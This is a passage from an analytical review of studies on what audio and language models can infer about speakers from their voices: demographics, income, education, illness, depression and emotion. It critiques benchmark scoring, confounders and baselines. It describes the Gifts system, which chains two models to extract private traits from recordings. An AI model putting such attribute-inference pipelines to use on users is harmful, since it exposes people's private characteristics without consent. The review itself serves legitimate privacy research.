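| Accent | 7 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 54.1 | 10 |
| Age | 4 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 50.3 | 7 |
| Weight | 4 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 43.8 | 6 |
| Income | 3 | 33.3 | 25.9 | 61.2 | 4 |
| Social stratum | 3 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 47.2 | 3 |
| Education | 4 | 25.0 | 14.5 | 58.3 | 1 |
| Health | 2 | 50.0 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 0 |

Wang, Lin and colleagues write that inference from audio beats the random baseline by 46.4%. That is the best model's margin on gender, the easiest trait, where it scored 96.4% against 50% for guessing. The average margin across all traits is about 26 points when the best model is chosen for each one, and even that overstates the models' ability because it uses the highest of 13 scores each time. The open models' averages clearly beat guessing only on gender, accent and age.

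Qwen3-Omni-Flash had the most striking results, scoring 61.2% on income and 58.3% on education. But it scored only 8.0% on social stratum, far below guessing, and it almost never refused to answer. A model that could really infer income and education from a voice should do better than that on social stratum.

The blind bias results cast more doubt on the income score. The team took each model's most common answer to silence and compared how often the model gave it for silence and for real recordings. Qwen3-Omni-Flash's answers changed a great deal when it received real recordings. Those of MERaLiON, another open model, hardly changed, and the team concludes that its answers about traits such as income come from bias rather than the audio. But MERaLiON had the second-highest income score, at 51.7%. A model that ignores the audio cannot, except by luck, score higher than the share of clips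 in the most common category. If MERaLiON did ignore it, about half the income clips must have the same label, although the team describes its categories as well balanced. Always choosing that label would then score about 52%, only about ten points below Qwen3-Omni-Flash.

A low blind bias rate doesn't show that a model is accurate either. A model could answer "male" nine times out of ten when given silence, and pick at random when given a voice. The team would count this large shift as a correction, even though random answers carry no information about the speaker.

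### Allowing for refusals

Because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, a cautious model can look less capable than it is. Answered accuracy, which counts only the questions a model answered, corrects for this:

answered accuracy = accuracy / (1 − refusal rate)

On education, GPT-4o-Audio scored 20.66% but refused 65% of the questions, so it was right on about 59% (20.66 / 35) of those it answered. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which refused almost none, scored 58.25%. GPT-4o-Audio's benchmark score is about a third of Qwen3-Omni-Flash's, even though it did just as well on the questions it answered. Excluding refusals also raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's income score from 34.6% to 64.4%, slightly above the highest score in the table.

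Answered accuracy can also mislead, because the questions a model refuses are not a random sample. For instance, GPT-4o-Audio may have answered only when the speaker sounded like a professor, in which case it could get most of its answers right by saying "doctorate" every time. From the published totals, its accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 20.66%, if it would have got every refused question wrong, to 85.66%, if it would have got them all right.

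The gender results show that the judge's refusal count is unreliable too. GPT-4o-Audio scored 4.26% and refused 63.44%, which gives an accuracy of 12% on the questions it was counted as answering. The judge probably counted many evasive answers, such as descriptions of the voice as calm and clear, as wrong answers instead of refusals. This is much more likely than the model naming the wrong gender 88% of the time, which would require it to hear the difference very well, since reversing its answers would make 88% of them right. Similar evasions may have lowered its education score, in which case 59% is an underestimate.

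Other models also have scores too low to result from guessing. Kimi-Audio scored 2.0% on income while refusing only 5.6% of the time, and Phi-4-Multimodal scored 0.06% on education. These models probably gave answers that the judge could not match to a category. A below-chance score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can't infer the trait.

The judge could also accept loose matches. Among the answers that HearSay presents as successes, the model estimates two speakers' ages at 50 to 60, with almost the same explanation, although one is labelled "senior adult" and the other "the elderly". In another, the model answers "teens" for a speaker labelled "young adult".

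### Where the health labels come from

No model beat guessing on health, and most scored between 43% and 50%. Correcting for refusals does not lift any model above 50%. The labels explain much of this. HearSay uses 1,452 recordings from *VocalSound*, for which Gong, Yu and Glass (2022) paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to record themselves laughing, sighing, coughing, clearing their throat, sneezing and sniffing. They also asked each person whether a cold, an allergy or another symptom might affect their speech that day, and 4% said yes.

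Healthy and ill participants alike coughed on request, so a model that infers illness from a cough will often be wrong. In one example of successful inference, a model's answer was that the speaker was likely ill because of a deep, low sigh, but every participant had to sigh. An allergy also probably leaves no trace in a few seconds of laughter. The near-chance scores are therefore very little evidence about whether these models could detect a real illness in ordinary speech. Other studies provide better evidence on that question.

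### What the words and the lecture hall give away

To show that the models used the voice and not the words, Wang, Lin and colleagues gave models written transcripts of the clips. Even the best transcript scores fell well below both the audio scores and random guessing. The researchers took this as confirmation that the information came from the voice alone.

A transcript with no useful information should produce scores at the level of guessing, not below it. The most likely reason for the lower scores is that models declined to guess. If a model reads two sentences about chemistry and is asked for the speaker's weight, it can sensibly reply that the text doesn't include that information, but the benchmark counts this as wrong. The health recordings contain no words, because Gong and colleagues screened out speech. A fairer comparison would make the model choose from the same list of categories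 in both conditions, and would report answered accuracy for each.

A model told to ignore the words may still use them. In the published examples, one model bases its guess of social class partly on vocabulary and sentence structure. Another supports its guess that the speaker has a doctorate by citing the formal, academic setting. That inference is sound, but it depends on the setting and would not work on the same person in a casual conversation. Lecture recordings may also reveal education through the echo of a large hall, the quality of the microphone or a practised delivery.

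Income is harder still to interpret, since few official biographies state what someone earns. A model may also recognise a celebrity in VoxCeleb2 by her voice, as GPT-4o could with Grant Sanderson, and recall her age instead of inferring it from how she sounds.

Accent is better controlled. In their explanations, models quote words such as "Stella", "slabs" and "snack", which come from a passage that accent researchers have speakers read aloud. If everyone reads the same text, models can't infer the accent from the words. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.1% on accent, against 14.3% for guessing, which is probably the strongest result in the benchmark after gender.

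### Reasoning aloud and a defensive prompt

HearSay also asked models to describe the voice and connect what they heard to the trait before answering. Qwen3-Omni-Flash reportedly gained 7.0 points on education, 10.8 on income and 22.1 on accent, but Kimi-Audio lost 13.7 points on income and Qwen2.5-Omni lost 23.5 on weight.

These changes don't fit the main results. Kimi-Audio scored only 2.0% on income and Qwen2.5-Omni only 19.1% on weight, so neither could have lost that many points. HearSay also describes the accent gain as a 4.5-fold improvement, but adding 22.1 points to Qwen3-Omni-Flash's main score of 28.4% would not double it. The reasoning experiment must have started from different scores, or the changes are relative and much smaller than they look. Either way, reasoning reportedly helped one newer model and hurt some others.

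The last experiment gave six models a defensive prompt with instructions to respect the user's privacy and avoid speculating about sensitive traits. The average refusal rate rose from 27.8% to 99.9% for income, from 5.2% to 58.0% for education and from 1.2% to 31.6% for age, but stayed at 0.9% for gender.

Wang, Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that inferences about physical traits are deeply ingrained. The wording of the prompt is a simpler explanation. It forbids only *speculative* inferences, and identifying gender with 95% accuracy is hardly speculation. It also makes an exception for inferences that are "crucial for the task", and the task was to infer the trait. Kimi-Audio refused 98% of questions about age under this prompt but 3% of those about gender, so it could follow the instruction but apparently did not apply it to gender. The new prompt also replaced the "Forensic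 Vocal Profiler" role with that of a helpful assistant, so some of the extra refusals may be due to that change rather than the privacy warning.

### AudioPrivacy: the same people talking, singing and walking

HearSay takes its labels for different traits from different groups of people. *AudioPrivacy* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead recorded 1,000 Chinese speakers on their own smartphones and collected the same 11 traits for each: age, gender, height, weight, shoulder width, waist, wrist, region, education, shoe size and shoe type. The 227 hours of audio include speech, singing, short vocal sounds such as coughs and yawns, and non-vocal sounds such as footsteps and claps. The final test uses 100 speakers who do not appear in the training data.

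To compare traits as different as gender and waist size, the team measured how much of a simple baseline's error a model removes. They call this *relative attribute leakage gain*:

- for categories, gain = 1 − (1 − F1 of the model) / (1 − F1 of always giving the most common answer)
- for numbers, gain = 1 − (average error of the model) / (average error of always giving the midpoint of the range)

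If guessing the midpoint is off by 10 centimetres on average for people's height and a model is off by 6, the model's gain is 0.4, or 40%. A model that does no better than guessing the midpoint gets zero.

The table gives some of the results as percentages. The team extended the speech encoder WavLM with a separate small network for each trait. They also tested Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general model, both as released and after *fine-tuning*, meaning further training on the 800 training speakers.

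| Trait | WavLM, speech | Qwen as released, speech | Qwen fine-tuned, speech | Qwen fine-tuned, footsteps and claps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93.3 | 86.2 | 94.9 | 31.5 |
| Height | 40.9 | 32.0 | 53.5 | 13.3 |
| Weight | 34.5 | 13.2 | 44.6 | 22.9 |
| Age | 25.0 | 0.0 | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Region | 29.4 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 34.5 |
| Education | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 16.5 |

As released, Qwen showed no gain on age, region or education, but after fine-tuning for three passes through the training data, it beat the specialised networks on more than half the traits. A general model's poor score is therefore weak evidence of what someone with labelled recordings could get out of it. The comparison may be uneven, however, because the team limited the specialised networks to three seconds of audio and mentions no such limit for Qwen.

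The released models' scores on body measurements are less impressive than they look. He, Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models can already perceive aspects of a speaker's physique. But one of them, MiMo-Audio, had gains of about 29% on height from speech and 30% from footsteps and claps, and 36% and 35% on shoulder width, yet no gain on gender. A model that can't tell men from women is unlikely to be able to judge shoulder width from sound. The baseline for height is the midpoint between the shortest and tallest person, which is a poor guess if most people are nearer one end, so a model can beat it by giving a typical height every time. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni had exactly the same gain on height from footsteps and claps, 29.40%, as one would expect if both gave everyone the same answer.

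The fine-tuned model's 53.5% on height is well above that level, so it learned something from speech. It may partly be relying on gender, since men are taller on average. Testing men and women separately would show how well it predicts height without that cue.

The strangest result was for region, which the fine-tuned model predicted nearly as well from footsteps and claps as from speech. One of the specialised networks did better with footsteps and claps (32.7%) than with speech (27.8%). Footsteps and claps carry no accent, so the model may have picked up on differences in local buildings, or in the phones that people in each region tend to own. Such differences could confound the speech results too, including those for education, where the model scored almost as well on singing as on speech. They could also reveal a real user's region even if she disguised her voice.

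### AP2 and Gifts: invented people and two models working together

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Man Behind the Sound*, looked for the most an attacker could extract by combining several recordings with several models. Their dataset, AP2, covers 12 traits, including habits, personality, occupation and marital status. To create 80 composite people, the team took speakers whose age, gender and accent were known, had experts find sounds typical of other traits, and randomly assigned those sounds to the speakers. The dataset also includes 40 characters from American television dramas that premiered after September 2024, so the models are unlikely to have read about them.

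The attack system, Gifts, pairs an audio model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a text model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To infer someone's income, it works as follows:

1. The text model reads a transcript and a description of the background sounds, and writes advice on what to listen for.
2. The audio model listens to the clip and makes a guess.
3. The text model writes short questions about clues that would support the guess, and the audio model answers each with "true", "false" or "uncertain".
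4. The text model decides whether the guess is reasonable. If not, the audio model makes a different one, and the text model picks the better of the two.
5. After repeating this for every clip of the person, the text model combines the results into one answer.

Gifts averaged 86.7 out of 100 on the composite people. Gemini alone averaged 76.9, and Claude, given only written descriptions and transcripts, averaged 69.6. Leaving out the questions about clues lowered the Gifts average to 79.5, so those questions seem to help.

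These scores include partial credit, so they are not percentages of right answers. For health, a model earns half the marks for getting the severity right, even if it names the wrong disease. Income has five levels, and a near miss earns part of the mark. If credit falls in equal steps from full marks to zero across the five levels, and all levels are equally common, always answering "middle income" would average 70. In a test of defences, the team added noise designed to make speech unintelligible to people and machines, and Gifts still averaged 46.2 overall and 57.8 for income. Some information may have survived the noise, but part of that score probably comes from guessing.

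Using invented people also changes what the test measures. An expert chose each background sound because it seemed typical of, say, a wealthy person's life. A model scores well if its answers match the expert's idea of what wealth sounds like, whether or not that idea is true of real people. The television characters have a similar problem, since actors and sound editors make a rich character sound rich. The health recordings came from separate collections of patients, so differences in recording conditions could also reveal the disease.

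Wang, Yang and colleagues also report that Gifts outscored humans, 89.8 to 67.3. The 50 human participants judged only three composite people. None of the participants described themselves as native English speakers, which may explain why they scored only 30.7 on English accents.

### Where the three studies agree

The studies used different recordings and scoring rules, but all found that most models can infer gender from a voice and that results depend heavily on how the models are prompted. In a preliminary test for the Gifts study, a more elaborate system prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on gender from 82.2% to 99.2% and lowered Qwen2-Audio's from 98.1% to 92.2%. HearSay gave all 13 models the same role to play, which may have suited some much better than others.

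Asking models to explain their answers had an uneven effect in both studies that tried it. When Wang, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio for reasons, its accuracy on accents fell from 39.6% to 26.7%. It correctly called one speaker Scottish when it only had to name the accent, but called the same speaker American when it also had to give reasons. The team saw no refusals in these preliminary tests, and most of the open models in HearSay rarely refused questions about gender, age or accent.

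The studies differ most on education. In AudioPrivacy, the models could barely infer it before fine-tuning, and in HearSay, 12 of 13 scored below chance, though the grading may partly explain this. On AP2's composite people, every model but one scored above 78 on education, even text models without access to the voice. AudioPrivacy and HearSay, the two studies that used real people's qualifications, therefore give little reason to think that general models of this generation could usually infer a user's education from her voice without being trained to do so.

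## Illness in the voice: from COVID-19 screening to general models

HearSay's health labels were too weak to show whether a model can detect illness from a voice. The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers much better labels, because many people took a laboratory test and could record themselves on a phone within days. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) report that by July 2022, 93 papers had presented evidence that software could detect the infection from coughs, breathing or speech, and 44 of them gave scores above 0.90. They tested the idea on a larger scale as part of the UK government's pandemic response and found that most of the apparent accuracy came from how people had entered the study.

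### Recruitment and labels

Volunteers joined the study by two routes between March 2021 and March 2022. Some were taking part in REACT, a survey that tested random samples from England's NHS patient register, whether or not people felt ill. The others had taken a test through NHS Test and Trace, usually because they had symptoms. On the study's website, each volunteer read out the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", breathed out sharply three times, and coughed on purpose, once and then three times in a row. They also listed their symptoms.

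The team took its labels from official records of PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material, instead of asking volunteers for their results. Volunteers needed a swab from the previous 48 hours, later extended to 72 (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022, preprint). The team excluded recordings that arrived more than ten days after the test result, and results from a laboratory under investigation for unreliable testing. That left 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive.

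The team trained three kinds of classifier on these recordings. When it split the volunteers at random into training and test groups, the best classifier reached an AUC of 0.846 using recordings of the spoken sentence.

An AUC can be worked out by hand for a small group. Suppose a classifier gives two infected people scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two uninfected people scores of 0.5 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair an infected person with an uninfected one, and the infected person has the higher score in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. A tie counts as half. For a rule that answers only yes or no, the calculation reduces to

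AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

where *sensitivity* is the share of ill people the rule flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people it correctly leaves alone.

The best audio model's AUC of 0.846 is about what a classifier would get by detecting only whether somebody had symptoms. In this sample, 96% of the infected people had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. The question "Do you have any symptoms?" therefore has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.73, which gives an AUC of 0.85 by the formula.

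### What remained after matching

To remove this advantage, the team used *matching*, which means balancing the two groups on factors that could reveal who was infected. Its test set had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each in every combination of sex, ten-year age band, recruitment route, asthma status and symptoms. The symptoms included a cough, a sore throat, shortness of breath and a runny or blocked nose.

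The audio classifier's AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.619 on the matched test set. It was 0.621 on a matched set of people who joined later in the study. Training the classifier on matched people raised the AUC on the first matched set only to 0.635.

Even some of this may have nothing to do with the virus. In one check, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person, which should have removed any trace of the infection. The AUC of a simpler classifier fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the chance level of 0.50. Something else in the recordings, such as the surroundings or an unreported symptom, seems to have differed between the groups, though they regard this evidence as inconclusive.

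Matching on symptoms suits a health service better than it suits someone worried about privacy, because a health service can ask people how they feel and a recording is useful only if it adds to their answers. A user who has not mentioned her sore throat may mind an assistant working out that she is ill, even if the only clue is a cough that anyone could recognise. The more relevant figure for her comes from a simulated general population in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. The audio alone had an AUC of 0.733, compared with 0.757 for symptoms and basic personal details, and 0.787 for all of these together. Adding audio therefore gave a small but statistically clear improvement, so the paper's title is slightly too strong. However, the combination was not consistently more useful than symptoms alone once the team had weighed the consequences of mistakes.

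### Detecting the room instead of the disease

Symptoms are connected with COVID-19, but a confounder can also be unrelated to the disease. In an invented example, a clinic records 100 people with a lung disease and 100 healthy volunteers, some in a room with a humming fan and the rest at home.

| | Fan | No fan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 90 | 10 |
| Healthy volunteers | 20 | 80 |

A classifier that learns "fan means disease" has a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 80% and an AUC of 0.85, without using anything in the voice. Testing it on new speakers would not expose the problem if they were recorded in the same rooms, but matching patients and volunteers on fan noise would. If the researchers keep 20 patients and 20 volunteers with the fan, and 10 of each without it, the classifier flags 20 of the 30 people in each group, and its AUC is 0.50. If people used it at home with no fan running,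 it would classify them all as healthy.

Something very similar happened in Alzheimer's research. The Pitt corpus is the field's largest public collection of recordings, in which patients and healthy older people describe a drawing of a kitchen scene. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, removed the speech from these recordings and trained a network on the silences between words, joined end to end. It distinguished patients from healthy participants with 98.9% accuracy, slightly better than the 97.2% it achieved on the full recordings. A network trained on the participants' speech also classified the participants from the interviewer's voice, with 83.1% accuracy.

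The likely cause is background noise that differed between the patients' recordings and the others. After the team reduced the noise and evened out the volume, accuracy on the silences fell to 63.1%. The recordings came from 168 patients and 99 healthy people, so always answering "Alzheimer's" would score about 63%. Accuracy on the full recordings fell only to 82%, so the speech contained information about the disease, or at least something that noise reduction does not remove. On Mandarin recordings of the same task, initial accuracy on the silences was 57.3%.

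In depression research, an interviewer's questions can reveal whether the person being interviewed is depressed. DAIC-WOZ is a set of 189 interviews in which an animated character called Ellie, controlled by a person in another room, talks to volunteers about their lives. The volunteers are labelled using a depression questionnaire. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained one text classifier on the volunteers' answers and another on Ellie's lines alone. The classifier trained on Ellie's lines had the higher F1, 0.88 compared with 0.85. If a volunteer mentioned a past diagnosis, Ellie would ask follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now", and the classifier learned to associate those questions with depression.

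Those scores come from only 35 interviews, so a single interview could account for most of the difference. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the comparison on 47 interviews held back for testing. One type of model still scored slightly higher with Ellie's lines (0.62 against 0.59), but the other scored clearly higher with the volunteers' answers (0.68 against 0.53). The interviewer's words gave a much larger advantage in an Italian collection of 116 interviews with human interviewers, where the second type of model scored 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participant's. An audio model that receives both sides of a conversation can also rely on the interviewer's words.

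### General models without task training

A general model given no further training on a collection cannot have learned the fan or the follow-up questions in it, unless the collection was in its original training data. It may still rely on the speaker's words. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is on the same scale as AUC, and guessing scores 50% on both.

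| Condition | Data | Input | Untrained model | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cognitive impairment | TAUKADIAL, 507 recordings | Audio | Qwen2-Audio | 59% balanced accuracy on the test set | 59.2% for the best trained baseline |
| Cognitive impairment or dementia | PROCESS, about 160 people | Audio | Qwen2-Audio | 56.3% balanced accuracy | 50% for guessing |
| Alzheimer's disease | ADReSS, 156 recordings | Audio and transcript | Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.6% AUC | 94.1% for a trained system |
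| Cognitive impairment | LEADS, over 300 people | Audio and transcript | Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.0% AUC | 96.2% for a trained text classifier |
| Depression | Primary-care visits | Transcript | GPT-OSS | 77.4% AUC | Better than every trained text classifier in the study |

The first two rows come from *Zero-Shot Cognitive Impairment Detection from Speech Using AudioLLM* (Shahin, Ahmed and Epps, 2025), which describes the model as comparable to trained systems. That is true on TAUKADIAL, but the trained baselines were weak, scoring between 46% and 59%. The model also needed a majority vote over five prompts to reach 59%. The best single prompt on the whole collection scored 57.5%, and telling the model to transcribe and analyse the speech before answering lowered its score. The PROCESS figure is for recordings of people describing a picture. The model did better when people had to name as many animals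 as they could in a minute, or words beginning with P, perhaps because such tasks bring out long pauses.

The next two rows come from *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?* (Wang, Rezaii and colleagues, 2026). Recording noise is less of a concern in ADReSS, a cleaned-up subset of the Pitt corpus, because a network trained only on its silences scored just 56.7% in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Qwen2.5-Omni did no better than guessing on ADReSS when asked directly. But the paper cites an earlier study in which the same model, with its weights unchanged, scored 83.3% after receiving some worked examples in the prompt and reasoning before it answered. An auditor who only asked directly would have concluded that the model could not detect dementia.

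The team also trained a small classifier on Qwen2.5-Omni's internal activations for ADReSS, without changing the model. The classifier reached an AUC of 88.9%, so the activations encoded the information even though the plain question did not elicit it. As with race in X-rays, much of that information may have been present before the language model processed the input. A classifier on Whisper's output reached 87.7% from the sound alone, while Qwen2.5-Omni also had a written transcript.

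On LEADS, a study of Alzheimer's disease in younger patients, the untrained model did much better than guessing, though its AUC varied widely between parts of the data. The words probably explain much of this, since a trained text classifier reached 96.2% from automatic transcripts alone. The depression result depends entirely on words, because *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) gave GPT-OSS, an open text model from OpenAI, only transcripts of recorded visits to the doctor. Depressed patients tended to use more sad language and refer to themselves more often. A cascaded voice system could make this inference too, though a question about the weather contains far less about the speaker's health than a visit to the doctor does.

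These are mostly small open models, and two of the three are several versions old, so their scores are a poor guide to what today's commercial voice systems could infer.

### After training

The figures here for Parkinson's disease and respiratory illness come from classifiers trained on top of audio encoders, not from chat models. In *SpeechDx*, Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to 12 encoders, including Whisper, and tested them on 27 tasks, nearly all related to health. The table gives the best encoder's AUC for some of these tasks, so the figures are slightly optimistic.

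| Condition | Dataset | Speakers | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | E-DAIC | 275 | 0.65 |
| Alzheimer's disease | DementiaBank | 291 | 0.75 |
| Parkinson's disease | MDVR-KCL | 37 | 0.82 |
| COVID-19 | Coswara | 2,086 | 0.79 |
| COVID-19 | COVID-19 Sounds | 5,303 | 0.70 |
| Respiratory symptoms | Coswara | 2,709 | 0.73 |
| Voice disorders | AVFAD | 709 | 0.93 |
| Aphasia, a language disorder often caused by stroke | AphasiaBank | 206 | 0.97 |

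Conditions that directly disrupt the voice or language were the easiest to detect. The Parkinson's score is high, but it is based on 37 people, and Whisper reached only 0.73. The depression score has a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.82, so the model may have done no better than guessing. The COVID-19 scores come from recordings that volunteers made on their own devices. Bhalla and colleagues did not match the groups on symptoms, so an AUC of 0.79 may reflect the same problem as the 0.846 in the UK study.

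The team then tested probes on conditions outside their training data. A probe trained to separate negative from other emotions reached an AUC of about 0.75 on depression, higher than any probe trained on depression. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different numbers of people, but it suggests that a system built to recognise moods could infer depression without being trained on depression labels. Probes trained on respiratory data also detected aphasia and dementia, with an AUC of 0.88. A difference in age between the healthy and ill groups could partly explain this result, since coughs and language disorders have no obvious connection. Bhalla and colleagues say that age and sex need further study.

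Other work on depression gives conflicting figures. In *ParaCalib*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had an unaltered Qwen3-Omni describe how each DAIC-WOZ volunteer spoke. A second language model then turned each description into seven numbers for properties such as pitch, pauses and energy. A small classifier trained on those numbers had an AUC of 83.3%, while five conventional audio systems scored between 54% and 58%. However, Qwen3-Omni had access to the words as well as the voice. When the team kept the description of the voice the same but changed the accompanying words, the second model's estimate of depression changed. Measuring how much the voice contributed would require a baseline that uses only the transcripts.

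*Synthetic Speech, Real Signal* (Polle, Parsons and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, controlled for the words and found a much weaker signal. Most of the team work for the company thymia. They used recordings of 30,537 English speakers and 6,253 Japanese speakers. In one task, everyone read the same paragraph, so the words could not reveal who was depressed. A simple classifier trained and tested on the Japanese readings had an AUC of 0.65. When the team trained it on English speakers instead, its AUC on Japanese speakers fell to 0.59. The classifier used at most ten seconds of speech, and longer recordings might reveal more.

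Fine-tuning also improved dementia detection. After several stages of further training, Wang, Rezaii and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-Omni reached an AUC of 93.6% on ADReSS, up from 47.6%. A conventional combination of Whisper and a text classifier reached about the same score, 94.1%, so the result does not suggest that the general model has an ability that specialised systems lack.

### What a positive result says about one user

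An AUC doesn't give the chance that a particular flagged user is ill. That chance is the *positive predictive value*, and it depends on how common the illness is:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

where p is the share of people who have the illness.

The classifier by Li and colleagues had a sensitivity of 77.1% and a specificity of 73.3% on DAIC-WOZ, where 30% of the volunteers counted as depressed. Few groups of ordinary users would have such a high share. The table applies these rates to 1,000 people.

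| Share who are depressed | Depressed and flagged | Not depressed but flagged | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the dataset | 231 | 187 | 55% |
| 10% | 77 | 240 | 24% |
| 5% | 39 | 254 | 13% |

If one user in ten is depressed, three out of four flags are wrong. The true share could well be higher, because the sensitivity and specificity measured in interviews may not hold for everyday requests. Bhalla and colleagues also note that health datasets tend to compare completely healthy people with people who have been ill for years, whereas a screening tool would need to detect early symptoms.

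A tool's published predictive value can be much higher than it would be in a population where the disease is less common. *Screening COVID-19 by Swaasa AI platform using cough sounds* reports a predictive value of 70.73% for a tool that combines coughs with reported symptoms. The pilot involved 183 people whom doctors suspected of having COVID-19, and about a third of them did. With the tool's stated sensitivity of 95.45% and specificity of 73.46%, the predictive value would fall to about 7% in a population where 2% are infected.

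Whether such a weak inference is worth acting on depends on how much harm a mistake does. Coppock and colleagues measure this in infections prevented. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 are infected, and people isolate when flagged by a rule with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 80%. The rule flags 13 infected people and 196 uninfected ones. If isolating an infected person prevents one infection, and the burden of isolating anybody is equivalent to 0.02 infections, the net benefit is equivalent to preventing about nine infections. If the burden is equivalent to 0.2 infections, the rule does net harm equivalent to about 29 infections.

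A false alarm costs an advertiser very little. In the example with 10% depression, 24% of flagged users are depressed, compared with about 3% of the others. A company selling sleeping aids could profit from showing ads only to the flagged group, even though most of that group would not be depressed. An insurer could also profit by charging more to the flagged group, whose average risk is higher, but 240 of the 317 people paying the higher price would not be depressed.

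The classifier also misses 23 of the 100 depressed users, and an assistant that took the absence of a flag as a sign that they were well might discourage them from seeking help. More recordings would not necessarily correct either kind of mistake. Someone who naturally speaks slowly and in a flat voice may trigger the same false alarm every time, and she cannot object if the system never mentions it.

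## LISTEN: whether models hear mood or read it in the words

In tests of mood, as in the depression interviews, the words often reveal the answer. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) tested GPT-audio, an OpenAI model that accepts sound and text, on scripted sentences that each express one of six emotions. From the transcript alone, GPT-audio named the right emotion 81% to 85% of the time, depending on the prompt. With the sound added, it was right 87% to 91% of the time. Most of that score was available from the text, so the higher figures alone don't show that GPT-audio is very good at hearing emotion.

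On lines from *Friends*, where the emotion depends more on delivery and context, the same model scored about 60% from the transcript. Adding the sound lowered its score to 58% with one prompt and 54% with the other.

### Four conditions and three kinds of input

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a benchmark called LISTEN to separate what models get from the words and from the voice. Its 7,939 multiple-choice questions fall into four conditions:

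- *Neutral words* (3,428 questions). Actors read plain sentences such as "Kids are talking by the door" in different emotional tones, so only the voice reveals the emotion.
- *Matching cues* (3,155 questions). The words and the voice express the same emotion. The clips come from podcasts, online monologues, *Friends* and acted dialogues.
- *Conflicting cues* (381 questions). In sarcastic lines from television, the words suggest one emotion and the voice another. An item of this kind is a *cue conflict*.
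- *No words* (975 questions). The clips contain only sounds such as laughs and sighs.

In the first three conditions, a model receives the transcript, the recording or both, and the correct answer can depend on which it receives. For a neutral sentence, the correct answer is always "neutral" if the model has the transcript, but it is the actor's emotion if the model has the recording. For a sarcastic line, the correct answer is the emotion of the words in the transcript or the emotion of the voice in the recording.

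### A baseline from the model's own habits

The majority baseline is the same for every model, whatever its habits. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculate what each model would score if it gave its usual mix of answers at random:

baseline = Σ pᵢqᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and qᵢ is the share of clips for which i is correct. Here is an invented example with three emotions:

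| Emotion | Share of answers (p) | Share of clips (q) | p × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Happy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Angry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The baseline is 45%. If this model scores 48%, it beats random guessing among three emotions by 15 points but beats its own baseline by only 3, so its answers have little to do with the individual clips. A program that always answers "neutral" would score 50%, equal to its baseline.

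### What the models scored

The table gives percentage accuracy for three of the models, with each model's own baseline in brackets.

| Condition | Input | Always the commonest answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | Text | 100 | 96.6 (96.6) | 85.4 (84.0) | 85.4 (84.1) |
| Neutral words | Audio | 16.9 | 34.9 (12.8) | 29.3 (11.3) | 34.0 (10.9) |
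| Neutral words | Both | 16.9 | 41.7 (12.9) | 25.3 (11.8) | 19.8 (11.8) |
| Matching cues | Text | 26.5 | 38.8 (15.7) | 38.7 (11.7) | 36.4 (15.7) |
| Matching cues | Audio | 26.5 | 37.6 (16.9) | 42.4 (15.8) | 36.6 (14.1) |
| Matching cues | Both | 26.5 | 40.2 (14.3) | 43.1 (15.5) | 38.6 (15.7) |
| Conflicting cues | Text | 39.0 | 31.8 (10.0) | 34.6 (12.2) | 34.0 (13.5) |
| Conflicting cues | Audio | 39.0 | 36.9 (22.5) | 37.4 (26.7) | 38.5 (29.5) |
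| Conflicting cues | Both | 39.0 | 42.6 (23.3) | 39.1 (25.2) | 39.1 (23.6) |
| No words | Audio | 32.6 | 15.7 (9.3) | 21.0 (12.6) | 22.7 (11.4) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 96.6% on neutral transcripts, which is much less impressive than it looks because every correct answer there is "neutral". The score only measures how often the model gives that answer, and the baseline is also 96.6%.

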